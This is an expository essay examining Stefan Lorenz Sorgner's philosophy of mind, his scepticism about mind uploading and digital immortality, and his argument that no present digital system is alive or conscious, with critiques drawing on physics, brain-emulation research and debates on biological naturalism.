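# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner on artificial intelligence, machine consciousness and mind uploading

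## Sorgner and his account of the mind

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner is a German philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome. He writes mostly about transhumanism, the view that people have an interest in using technology to go well beyond present human limits. He defends human enhancement, especially by gene technology, but he doubts that anyone will soon move a mind into a computer. He also holds that no digital system is yet alive, and therefore that none is conscious. These positions rest on his account of the mind, which he came to largely through Nietzsche.

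Sorgner told Žarko Paić in *An interview with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner* that he had read all of Nietzsche's major writings by the age of twenty. He studied among analytic philosophers in London, then took his doctorate under the postmodern philosophers Wolfgang Welsch and Gianni Vattimo. His early books, *Metaphysics without Truth* (2007) and a German study of human dignity after Nietzsche (2010), are works of Nietzsche scholarship. A 2009 article linked this work to his later subject by presenting Nietzsche as an ancestor of transhumanism, a connection that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had denied. Sorgner's *On Transhumanism* appeared in English in 2020, followed in November 2021 by his best-known book, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, which he dates to 2022. He founded and edits the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. The latest statements of his position are the book *Euro-Transhumanism*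 and the chapter *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, both from 2026.

### The mind as part of nature

Sorgner is a naturalist who holds that human beings, including their minds, belong wholly to the natural world and have no immaterial soul. He nevertheless agrees with the tradition he attacks that we have a mind, since otherwise, he told Paić, we could not feel, perceive or think. He therefore differs from philosophers who treat talk of minds as a mistake.

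He then denies that this mind is immaterial. On his reading, Western philosophers from Plato to Kant explained reason by joining something unchanging and non-material to a body, and Catholic doctrine holds that the rational soul arrives at fertilisation. Sorgner instead traces reason to language. In his answer to five critics of the cyborg book (Sorgner, in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*), he writes that a genetic mutation enabled our ancestors to develop language, and that each child then acquires language, and with it reason, from the people around it. On this account, humans differ from other animals by degree, and their minds are embodied. He calls human beings "psychophysiologies", organisms whose bodily and mental sides are inseparable and whose rationality evolved and is still evolving.

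The argument depends mostly on the evolutionary step. If evolution and upbringing explain how people come to reason, a soul adds nothing to the explanation. This is a reason to prefer the simpler account, but it does not disprove the soul, because a dualist can accept the whole history and still insist that it leaves conscious experience unexplained. Sorgner would probably agree, since he said in an interview with Antonio and Nahra (2021) that science cannot settle whether a materialist, an idealist or his own psychophysiological picture of the world is right.

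"Embodied" also covers two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim, that every mind needs some physical basis, follows from naturalism. The stronger claim, that a mind needs a living, organic body, does not follow from naturalism alone, since a computer is as much a part of the natural world as a brain is. Sorgner's doubts about uploading rely on the stronger claim, so he has to argue for it separately, by appealing to what it takes to be alive.

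Sorgner also holds that a person is always changing and has no clear border. He points out that we consist of more non-human than human cells, that our language comes from others, and that smartphones and avatars may be part of a person. He distinguishes this relational view of the person from relational ethics, in which a person's duties and standing depend on family or social role. He described to Antonio and Nahra a Chinese teenager who passed a university entrance exam but could not take up his place because his father had not repaid a debt. Sorgner thinks that our ties to others make us what we are, but that they do not make the son responsible for his father's debt.

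The remark about cells can be checked against published estimates. The popular figure used to be ten bacteria for every human cell. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body*, traced the bacterial half of that ratio to one rough calculation from the 1970s. They estimated 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells in a man of 70 kilograms, a ratio of 1.3 with an uncertainty of 25 per cent. For a reference woman, the ratio was 2.2. Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, raised the estimate of human cells to about 36 trillion for a man and 28 trillion for a woman. Combined with the older bacterial counts, these numbers give a ratio close to 1 for men and about 1.6 for women. A 2025 review of microbiome myths, *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, also describes the two populations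 as roughly equal.

So bacteria probably outnumber human cells in women, but the numbers are too close to call in men. Sender and colleagues note that each bowel movement empties a quarter to a third of the colon, where nearly all the bacteria live, and this can tip the ratio in men towards human cells. The ratio is ten to one only if one leaves out red blood cells and other human cells without a nucleus. The bacteria weigh about 200 grams, or 0.3 per cent of body weight.

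Sorgner's argument depends little on the claim about a majority, because he only needs to show that other organisms live in us and affect how we function. But he lacks a criterion for what counts as part of a person. Gut bacteria, a mother tongue and a telephone are connected to a person in very different ways, and even if the border between a person and the surroundings is blurred, most things can still fall clearly on one side or the other.

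### "We have always been cyborgs"

Sorgner takes "cyborg" to mean a steered organism, whereas most people picture a body with machine parts. His reading relies on the origin of "cyber" in the Greek word for a helmsman. In a 2022 podcast with Luke Robert Mason, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs w/ Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, he said that "cyber" covers "any type of steering". Children are born without language, and their parents upgrade them by teaching it to them. School adds mathematics, history and music. Natasha Beranek's review, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, extends this series of upgrades to vaccination and then to brain-computer interfaces such as Elon Musk's Neuralink, which on this view are simply the next step.

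Sorgner explained to Paić that the thesis also implies we have never been human, if "human" means an immaterial mind in a material body. On this view, there was never an untouched natural person for technology to spoil.

Sorgner deliberately uses "cyborg" so broadly that the word no longer separates a brain implant from a lesson. He told Mason that gene technologies and brain-computer interfaces are not categorically different from what humans have always done. Parents have a duty to send a child to school so that it learns to reason better. If a genetic change served the same end, he argues, only its reliability and side effects would remain to be discussed. He adds that some education amounts to child abuse, so the similarity to schooling does not make every intervention acceptable.

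Other writers use the word "cyborg" more narrowly. In a distinction that appears in *Cyborgs in the Everyday*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles counts people with pacemakers, artificial joints or drug implants as cyborgs in the technical sense and calls those who only live among information technology "metaphoric cyborgs". Speer (2026), in *The repaired man or the man with extras*, sets out to define a "medical human-cyborg" from existing medical devices alone. A schoolchild is at most a metaphoric cyborg under either approach.

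The claim that a lesson can be undone and an implant cannot is a weak defence of the narrow sense, because nobody can simply decide to unlearn a mother tongue. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a similar argument against genetic enhancement. Beranek reports that Sorgner responds by citing research on gene silencing, which may make some genetic changes reversible.

Control looks like a better place to draw the line. A teacher works through what the pupil understands, and the pupil can later dispute it. An implant can act on the brain without involving understanding at all, and whoever maintains its software may be able to change it years later. Sorgner could class this as a side effect, but a device that works exactly as designed may still leave someone else in control. An infant learning its first words has no say either, so early upbringing is closer to the implant than a history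 lesson is. Sorgner's own views allow him to accept the point about control. When the philosopher Steven Umbrello accused him of treating technologies as mere tools, he replied that they carry norms and values in their design and alter who we are. The cyborg thesis is a good answer to anyone who objects to implants as unnatural. It is not much use for deciding whether to accept a particular implant, because the word "cyborg" now obscures the differences that matter to that decision.

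### His place among the transhumanists

One of the two ways Sorgner sorts transhumanists is by technology. Silicon-based transhumanists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect enhancement mainly through computers and uploaded minds, while carbon-based transhumanists expect it mainly through biotechnology. Sorgner is a carbon-based transhumanist, and he classes brain-computer interfaces as carbon-based too, because their users remain embodied.

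The sociologist Steve Fuller finds this timid. He calls Sorgner's position bioconservative and "cishuman", a term modelled on "cisgender", and warns against tying naturalism to the current scientific consensus, because views of what is possible have changed so often. Sorgner asks what else he could base his reflections on. That seems right as an answer about what to believe today. Fuller's warning would count against a claim that silicon-based persons are impossible, but Sorgner considers them only unlikely in the near future. He also leaves open whether posthumans, the beings that enhancement might one day produce, will still belong to the human species.

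Sorgner also sorts transhumanism by intellectual lineage. In the 2026 chapter, he lists four variants: the fundamental transhumanism of the biologist Julian Huxley; the original transhumanism of the philosopher Max More; the classic transhumanism of Bostrom; and his own Euro-Transhumanism. He traces the term "transhumanism" to Huxley in 1951. All four variants aim to go far beyond present limits, but he says only classic transhumanism has a clear conception of perfection. Euro-Transhumanism rejects perfection and immortality as goals, and aims for a longer healthy life and democratic control of data.

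The two classifications do not match. Under classic transhumanism, Sorgner discusses Musk, who worries about superintelligent machines, but also the investor Peter Thiel and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, whose main interest is the biology of ageing. So "classic" does not mean "silicon-based", and an argument against uploading does not affect much of the classic camp. The new label has started some discussion. Nutas (2026) edited a volume on the contrast, *Classical vs. Euro-Transhumanism*, though it appears in a series that Sorgner edits.

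Sorgner's position also has two older names, weak transhumanism and metahumanism. Weak transhumanism is his non-utopian version, which sets no single ideal of the good life. For instance, Sorgner accepts that a body needing less food and water would count as enhanced for someone living in space, and that deafness might be an advantage in some cultures. Metahumanism is his name for a position between transhumanism and critical posthumanism, the movement in the humanities that rejects the sharp division of humans from the rest of nature. He explained to Antonio and Nahra that the Greek *meta* means both "beyond" and "in between". He wants to get beyond the division of mind from body, and he takes naturalism and a liking for technology from transhumanists and perspectivism from critical posthumanists. The artist Jaime del Val, with whom he proposed metahumanism in 2010, sees more conflict between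 the two movements, because del Val regards transhumanism as humanism carried to excess.

### Perspectivism and Danaher's objection

Perspectivism is Sorgner's view that every fundamental philosophical judgement is an interpretation, which can be false but need not be. How strongly he asserts anything about minds depends on this view. He starts from the familiar idea that a judgement is true if it corresponds to the facts. He argues that because everything in the world constantly changes while the words of a judgement stay fixed, it is hard to see how the judgement could correspond to anything. He told Antonio and Nahra that naturalism also supports perspectivism, since if the intellect evolved because it was useful, we have no special reason to expect it to reveal the ultimate nature of things.

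Sorgner can still accept science, because he asks only that it work reliably. Someone who rejects science and then boards a plane contradicts himself in practice. In the 2026 chapter, Sorgner gives a longer list of kinds of truth (philosophical, religious, scientific, human and cultural) and allows that a person might be a perspectivist in philosophy and a monotheist in religion.

John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway who is sympathetic to transhumanism, thinks that what Sorgner calls alethic nihilism in the cyborg book defeats itself. In *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, Danaher (2023) understands it as the view that claims about the world are neither true nor false. Sorgner derives this view from the premise that the world is in continual becoming, which is itself a claim about the world. If the premise is neither true nor false, it cannot support the view. If it is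 true, then at least one judgement corresponds to reality and the view is wrong. Danaher adds that change is no obstacle to truth, since it can be true that he wore a blue jumper yesterday and false that he is wearing one today. He also asks why anyone should become a transhumanist if "a longer healthy life is good" has no better claim to truth than its opposite.

Sorgner replies that the example of the jumper is irrelevant, because perspectivism concerns only fundamental philosophical judgements. He accepts that empirical statements can be true or false, that scientific ones can be reliable, and that "1 and 1 equals 2" is true by definition. He also holds that perspectivism is itself an interpretation, so it can be false, though that doesn't mean it is. In his view, people are motivated by values that their time and culture make plausible, and he is content to argue for his own values on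 that basis.

The reply succeeds against the charge of plain self-contradiction, because a person can consistently believe that any of her philosophical beliefs might be mistaken, including this one. But that doctrine is milder than the one Danaher attacked. In the passage Danaher quotes from the book, Sorgner writes that where there is only continual becoming, a judgement "cannot correspond to anything". If truth is correspondence and correspondence is impossible, then no philosophical judgement can be true, including perspectivism, and Danaher's dilemma applies again. Sorgner can escape it by dropping the claim that correspondence is impossible. He spoke more carefully with Antonio and Nahra, saying that it "might be impossible" to apply the correspondence theory.

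His further argument needs the same correction. Sorgner says that in 2,500 years no philosopher has produced a true philosophical judgement, but a perspectivist cannot know this. It is easier to defend the claim that no one has *proved* such a judgement true. That claim is a reason for modesty, but it does not show that the world is in permanent flux.

The modest version is enough for his philosophy of mind. It treats his claim that no computer program has a metabolism as an empirical statement, true or false in the ordinary way, and his claim that the mind is not immaterial as an interpretation. He prefers this interpretation because it fits the findings of biology and does not require a soul. A dualist who can account for the same findings has not been refuted, but still has to explain what the soul is for.

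## Why he doubts mind uploading and digital immortality

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Sorgner thinks it is not a realistic option for the coming decades, though he does not claim it is impossible. He considers it an open question in physics whether anyone could digitise a personality without losing part of it. He also thinks the topic distracts people from pressing questions about digital data and privacy.

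He bases the first claim on the fact that nobody has yet produced a living digital entity, which he considers a precondition for a conscious one. He told Paić that he sees no plausible way for this to happen in the coming decades, and he ruled it out for the next hundred years in conversation with Mason.

He told both interviewers that the debate about uploading resembles medieval debates about how many angels fit on the point of a needle. (The needle seems to come from later satire, though Thomas Aquinas did ask whether several angels can be in one place.) Sorgner means that the question made sense to people who believed in angels, just as uploading makes sense to people who think of everything in terms of computers. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody could make progress on counting angels, whereas neuroscientists can map and model small brains and see how far they get.

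### The argument from discrete units

Sorgner's argument about digitisation dates from 2019. John Cabot University's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can move a personality onto silicon without loss unless the world consists of discrete units.
2. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that we can interpret some phenomena only as waves, which suggests that the world is a continuum.
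3. Energy turns up only in whole multiples of Planck's constant, which suggests that the world is discrete.
4. The science is therefore inconclusive, and it is doubtful whether anyone could digitise a person.

He repeated the argument to Mason in 2022, adding that Planck's constant "could be the ones and zeros".

The third step is wrong because Planck's constant, *h*, is not an amount of energy. Its unit is the joule-second, energy multiplied by time, so it has to be multiplied by a frequency to give an energy. Light of frequency *f* exchanges energy in packets of size *hf*. Because the frequency can take any value, the packets can have any size, and there is no smallest unit of energy from which everything else is built. An electron bound in an atom has separate energy levels, but a free electron can have any energy. The theory that predicts the separate levels treats space and time as continuous.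 A continuous guitar string likewise produces only certain notes. Quantised energy therefore does not show that space and time are discrete, though they may still turn out to be at some far smaller scale.

The second step has a similar problem. The uncertainty principle limits how sharply a particle's position and momentum can both be defined, since the product of the two uncertainties is at least *h*/4π. The principle does not show that the world is a continuum. If anything, it supports the case for uploading, because it limits how much fine detail there is to record. A brain of finite size and energy has only a finite number of states that any measurement could reliably distinguish.

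Quantum theory offers a better argument for Sorgner's conclusion. Measuring a qubit, the simplest quantum system, gives one of only two results, yet no procedure can perfectly copy a qubit in an unknown state. So even discreteness would not guarantee lossless copying. But this matters for uploading only if a personality depends on the brain's exact quantum state, which nobody has shown.

### Whether a copy has to be lossless

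Sorgner told Mason that digitising a continuous being would lose something that "might be an extremely important part" of who we are. His argument depends mostly on whether the lost part is important, which he leaves open. Engineers routinely digitise continuous signals, and they ask whether the loss is larger than the noise already in the signal.

In a made-up example, a signal ranges over 100 millivolts, about the swing in a neuron's voltage when it fires, and carries 0.1 millivolts of random noise. Two values closer together than the noise are practically indistinguishable, so the signal has about 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 distinguishable levels. Each reading therefore needs about 10 binary digits, or bits, which can label 1,024 levels. A finer recording would mostly capture noise. Similarly, if nothing in the signal changes faster than 1,000 cycles a second, slightly more than 2,000 readings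 a second are enough to reconstruct it. About 20,000 bits a second would then capture nearly everything usable in a signal that is continuous in both voltage and time.

In a system as sensitive as a brain, the small errors could grow until the copy and the original were thinking different thoughts. But noise would also lead the same brain to different thoughts if someone could start it twice from the same state, and a person survives that kind of variation every minute.

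Sorgner himself gives a reason to accept an imperfect copy. He told Mason that the body replaces all its cells every seven years while memory and personality carry on. That figure is wrong for the brain, since most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime. But the molecules inside them are replaced, which is enough for his point. Evidently, not every physical detail has to stay the same for us to remain who we are.

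Requiring a copy of every detail also makes the task enormous. In *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, the Slovenian philosopher Žalec (2025) cites calculations from research on teleporting a human body. Sending all the data in one body over a 6G network would take 700,000 times the age of the universe, though he adds that faster networks might manage it in 150 years.

People who work on emulating brains ask for much less. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". But nobody knows which level to choose. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful model may also need particular proteins, hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. The 10 bits in the illustration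 above would be no use if voltage were the wrong thing to measure. This uncertainty supports Sorgner's doubt far better than Planck's constant does, and fits his view that the mind is embodied.

### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An upload would have to be an emulation. To build one, researchers have to map a brain's wiring, record its activity and run a model that combines the two.

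Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, an international team completed the first map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It covers about 166,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

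Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, no method could simultaneously record the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recordings and maps also rarely come from the same individual, partly because mapping destroys the brain, which technicians fix chemically, slice and photograph.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model lacks plasticity, meaning its connections do not change with experience, so the fly cannot form memories. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to live on in a computer, especially if, as Sorgner thinks, a person is always changing.

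A Stanford project studies the human brain, but at a much coarser scale. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Functional MRI, one of the team's two methods, cannot resolve single neurons. The "digital twin" may be useful to science, but it will not be an uploaded person.

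A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and the fly model still lacks memory. All this supports Sorgner's claim about the coming decades, but not his remark about the next hundred years. AI could shorten the wait, since it already does much of the work of tracing neurons.

Fuller's warning about relying on the current scientific consensus applies to such forecasts. In *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, he calls the difference between possible and impossible "a shifting goalpost", because research changes what the key terms mean. He mentions the physicists Roger Penrose and Max Tegmark, who have tried in different ways to revise what counts as consciousness and life. He takes from Francis Bacon the advice to keep testing apparent limits, because they may not be real. Sorgner replies that new scientific revolutions are likely but that he has no basis for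 guessing their content. He calls describing the world a hundred years from now "futurology" and leaves it to science-fiction authors and clairvoyants.

Past revolutions show that some of today's limits will be overcome, but not which ones, so Fuller gives no particular reason to expect uploading. But Sorgner's "not in the next hundred years" is also a forecast, and by his own standard, he can speak only about the coming decades.

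### Consciousness and the copy problem

Weir, in *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, separates the question of whether technology can reproduce the functions of a nervous system from the questions of whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be oneself. The argument about discrete units bears directly only on the first question. Even an error-free emulation of a human brain might have no experiences, and Sorgner's reasons for expecting none concern life, not precision.

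The upload might also be someone else. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, notes that if a person can be uploaded to one computer, the same person could be uploaded to a second. The two uploads would be two individuals, so they could not both be identical with the one person who was scanned. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, concludes that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a novel, in which case there could be many of you, just as there can be many copies of a book. *Mind Uploading & the Construction of Identity* defends a more permissive view, on which personal identity is socially constructed, using the reincarnation of the Dalai Lama as an analogy.

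Sorgner does not address the copy problem in the 2019 argument or in his conversations with Mason and Paić. He comes closest in the remark about cells, from which he infers that the information in them can pass to new ones. But a body replaces its material gradually, and there is only ever one candidate for being the same person. A scan produces a second candidate or, with present methods, a copy and a dead original.

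He could use the problem to his advantage, because it would remain even if the world were discrete and the copy perfect. But he would also have to say more about persons. If they have no clear borders, as he believes, he may find it hard to rule out that an upload is the same person, and the social view might suit him better.

### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is very likely true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, in which case we probably do too. His argument does not establish which is true. Elon Musk favours the third and thinks it very unlikely that we live in "base reality".

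Sorgner answers Musk by pointing out that no digital life exists and by using the argument about discrete units. In *Transhumanism Without Mind Uploading and Immortality*, Sorgner (2021) adds that the simulation argument presupposes that people can be uploaded, because it treats a human being as software running on a body.

Bostrom has to assume that a computer could produce conscious minds, but not that an existing person could be transferred to one, with or without loss, because the minds could begin inside the simulation. Musk would not accept Sorgner's premise that no digital life exists so far, because if we were in a simulation, we would be digital life ourselves. Sorgner would do better to argue that no computer of any kind could produce a mind, but he does not claim to know that.

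Sorgner is more convincing when he objects, as Beranek reports, that the argument is "largely irrelevant" in practice. It is hard to see which decision about medicine or privacy would change if Musk were right.

It is less clear whether uploading itself is a harmful distraction. Sorgner told Mason that he would not want it to become politically influential, because it would take money that could reduce suffering elsewhere. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world currently work directly on brain emulation, and some of them hope to use it to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders. Sorgner mostly means that uploading distracts the public, which he told Paić helps "Musk and his friends" with journalists. He does see some intellectual value in the topic, since it makes people think about what they are.

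He also denies that uploading is a key element of transhumanism, arguing that Julian Huxley would otherwise not count as a transhumanist. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Transhumanism* (2022) disagrees and says the movement's core argument is that the mind is reducible to information. Huxley's case shows that one can be a transhumanist without believing in uploading, but not that the belief is marginal today. Fuller points out that Kurzweil, More and Martine Rothblatt had the move to silicon very much in mind when they revived the movement in the 1990s.

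### Immortality and a longer healthy life

Even a successful upload would not live forever. In *Immortality as Utopia and the Relevance of Nihilism*, first published in 2017, Sorgner (2021) points out that the solar system will last about another five billion years. Our descendants might move to another one, but eventually the universe will either come to a standstill or collapse, and no hard drive would survive that. He concludes that most transhumanists, being naturalists, cannot mean "immortality" literally.

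The end of the universe rules out living forever, but someone who wants to upload herself would probably be content with a billion years.

Sorgner reads "immortality" as a metaphor for a long and healthy life. He also considers the word good publicity, because it attracts journalists and donors and gets transhumanists discussed even in theology departments. He cites Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for radical life extension but has conceded that "of course" we will still die. The philosopher Russell Blackford objected that Sorgner was too quick to deny that transhumanists seek physical immortality. Sorgner allowed that Blackford might be right, but repeated that immortality and naturalism are incompatible.

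Sorgner has become more critical of the word "immortality". In the 2017 essay he credited transhumanists with using it to draw attention to a worthwhile goal. In the 2026 chapter he calls it "disingenuous" and wants people to speak only of extending the healthspan, the years a person spends in good health. He cites survey research in which as many as 80 per cent of respondents wanted to live past 120, provided they were healthy.

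He thinks this goal is realistic because technology has already lengthened lives. He told Mason that life expectancy has doubled in 200 years, and that the human record of 122 years need not be the limit, since Greenland whales can live for more than 200. But much of the rise in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood, which does not show that we can slow ageing. The whales show that a mammal can live that long, but not that we could safely give humans the genes responsible.

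Fuller thinks Sorgner is wrong to treat immortality as a purely theological idea. He cites two nineteenth-century biologists. Claude Bernard made the conquest of death the goal of medicine, and August Weismann found a material basis for immortality in the germ plasm, the hereditary material that passes from one generation to the next. Weismann's example gives transhumanists little support, because the hereditary material survives, not the person. Bernard's example is closer to what transhumanists want, and it shows that a serious scientist could aim to defeat death without talking about the soul.

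Garasic, in *Some of the Critical Aspects of Sorgner’s “On Transhumanism”*, makes the opposite complaint, that Sorgner still pursues immortality under another name. The complaint has some merit, since Sorgner sets no upper limit on the healthy life he hopes for. But his goal differs from immortality because he would count ten more years in good health as a success, whereas someone who wanted to live for ever would not.

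## Whether silicon-based systems could be conscious or have moral status

Sorgner's main argument against conscious machines has nothing to do with digitising a personality, and it applies equally to an AI system that copies nobody. He told Paić that being alive "seems to be a prerequisite" for a digital entity to become conscious, self-conscious or able to feel. Together with his views about life, this gives the following argument:

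1. A digital entity could be conscious, self-conscious or feeling only if it were alive.
2. Anything alive has a metabolism, the processes by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to maintain itself.
3. No digital entity has a metabolism.
4. So no digital entity is alive, and none is conscious.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only the systems that exist now. It is also tentative, because the first premise is qualified by the word "seems".

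### Hawking's computer virus

Sorgner defended the link between life and metabolism against the physicist Stephen Hawking. In 1994 Hawking told a computer trade show in Boston that computer viruses should count as life (Watts, *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*, 1994). His lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996) defines life as any ordered system that resists the general drift towards disorder and reproduces itself. Such a system usually has instructions and a mechanism that carries them out. Biologists call these genes and metabolism, but Hawking thinks neither has to be biological. He admits that a computer virus has only the instructions and uses the "metabolism" of the computer it infects. He answers the objection that such a parasite is not alive by arguing that most forms of life, ourselves included, are parasites, because they feed on other living things.

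Sorgner replied in his 2018 book *Schöner neuer Mensch*. According to John Cabot University, he argued that self-replication is not enough, because a computer virus cannot autonomously generate the energy it needs. In his 2026 chapter, he adds that the same is true of ordinary viruses, which cannot generate energy by eating either.

Hawking's point about parasites is weak. A tapeworm depends on its host for food, but its own cells use that food to grow, whereas a virus has no metabolism of its own. People who eat bread depend on wheat in the same way that a tapeworm depends on its host, so their dependence doesn't show that a virus is alive. Sorgner therefore has the stronger position, provided that life requires a metabolism of one's own.

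Sorgner's claim that biologists disagree with Hawking is less well supported. Watts quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who agreed that computer viruses are about as alive as ordinary ones but added that this is "not very alive". Dawkins was treating life as a matter of degree. That should suit Sorgner, who believes that humans, apes, plants and perhaps even stones differ only in degree. But if a program can be slightly alive, he has to say how alive something must be before it can feel. In 2020 he himself left open whether self-replicating viruses are a kind of life.

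Even if Hawking were right that the virus is alive, that would not make it conscious. Bacteria are alive, and few people think they feel anything. Sorgner would lose his reason for denying that any digital entity is conscious, but that would not be a reason to think one is.

### What a self-charging robot lacks

Strictly speaking, no organism generates energy. Plants take it from sunlight and animals take it from food. A robot that drives to a socket to charge its battery also takes energy from outside. So Sorgner's wording does not explain why the animal is alive and the robot is not.

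The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, separates three senses of "metabolism":

| Sense | What it requires | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Depending on energy to exist | Any running program |
| Stronger | Having one's own supply of energy and spending it on behaviour | Some robots, and all organisms |
| Biological | Using energy to build and maintain one's own body as well | Organisms only |

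Her example of the middle sense is a pair of robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which Grey Walter built around 1950. They moved about the floor, stopping occasionally to recharge their batteries.

Such a robot does not make its own body. Electricity turns its wheels but does not produce them, and somebody has to replace them when they wear out. An animal builds and repairs its legs using what it eats. It also stores surplus energy, releases it when needed and gets rid of waste. Boden allows that a metabolism might stop for a time, perhaps in a frozen spore, as long as it can start again, but switching a robot back on restores only its behaviour.

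*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes a similar distinction in reply to the suggestion that data centres metabolise because they consume energy. It argues that training an AI system changes numbers on fixed hardware, whereas an embryo physically constructs itself.

In Boden's biological sense, then, no present computer or robot has a metabolism. This sense may exclude more than Sorgner wants, because it also makes purely virtual life impossible. Boden discusses Tierra, a virtual world by the botanist Tom Ray in which strings of code copy themselves, compete and evolve, some as parasites on others. However long they evolve, they will have no bodies to maintain. If Sorgner adopts the biological sense, he has to look for silicon-based life among machines that build themselves. Hawking imagined such machines landing on distant planets and mining material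 for their successors. Boden would probably not count even these, because she thinks that metabolism in the full sense needs biochemistry.

### Whether feeling requires life

Sorgner writes in the 2026 chapter that all conscious beings are carbon-based and alive. This may be true of every known case, but all the known cases descend from a common ancestor on Earth, and they also share cells and DNA. The same evidence would support the claim that consciousness needs carbon, which Sorgner does not accept, so he needs another reason to hold that something must be alive in order to feel.

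The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a position he calls a form of biological naturalism. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his account, consciousness serves to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it does not eat, whereas a language model has no body that deteriorates when it answers badly. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth also thinks that a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism, because some neurons interact with it directly.

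This is the kind of explanation Sorgner needs, because it connects feeling with self-maintenance, which present machines lack. But it does not yet show that feeling requires self-maintenance.

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, offer an argument that functionalists can use, though they allow that biology may matter. They imagine surgeons replacing a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information in the same way. The patient behaves as before and insists on being conscious. Someone who thinks the living tissue itself was essential must say that the patient's consciousness may have changed or disappeared, but no experiment could support this, because tests of consciousness ultimately rely on reports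 and other behaviour.

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that such a view could still be true. The case also gives functionalists only limited support, because if identical reports cannot show that the experience has gone, they cannot prove that it has survived either. A functionalist can reply that we believe other people's reports without proof, but those people have ordinary brains.

A biological naturalist can avoid the problem by claiming that living tissue processes information in ways that no machine can. Klatzmann and Doerig consider this claim testable, but they want evidence both that the ability is unique to living things and that it matters for consciousness. They point out that brains need neurons to add whole numbers, but calculators can add them without neurons. They also point out that weather models on digital computers capture the size and speed of hurricanes, even though the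 atmosphere is continuous and chaotic.

They set aside the old objection that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. But Sorgner's argument depends on a very similar point, that a simulated metabolism does not keep a body alive. If feeling is like addition, any system that performs the right operations will have it, but if it is like wetness, even a perfect simulation of a living body might feel nothing. Nobody knows which comparison is right, and learning more about language models would not settle it. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly describes the disagreement as mainly about what consciousness is.

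*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes an intermediate position, organismic functionalism, which holds that consciousness requires functions like those of an organism, such as self-maintenance and the regulation of internal states, but that another material might be able to perform them. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, the mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner similarly suspects that most of the properties Seth discusses are not unique to living systems. Seth himself thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as systems become more brain-like or life-like.

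Sorgner could adopt this position without giving up much. It would let him explain why today's chatbots probably feel nothing while leaving open the possibility of silicon-based persons. But he would have to say what metabolism contributes to feeling and ask whether a machine could get the same thing another way. Until he does, his first premise remains a reasonable conjecture. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) concludes that high confidence about whether AI systems can be conscious is hard to justify, so he has good reason to keep the word "seems".

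### Silicon-based persons in the future

Sorgner's answer to Fuller showed that he thinks silicon-based persons are scientifically unlikely in the near future but not impossible. He leaves open both that humans may develop into silicon-based entities and that algorithms may evolve into persons. He uses "technological singularity" for the point at which silicon-based algorithms, usually embodied ones, evolve independently of human intervention, and he told Paić that this point is not near.

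This forecast does not follow from the argument about metabolism. Even if every premise is true today, an engineer could build a self-maintaining machine next year. Feeling also might not require life, in which case we could not infer from the absence of digital life when machines will become conscious or whether some already are.

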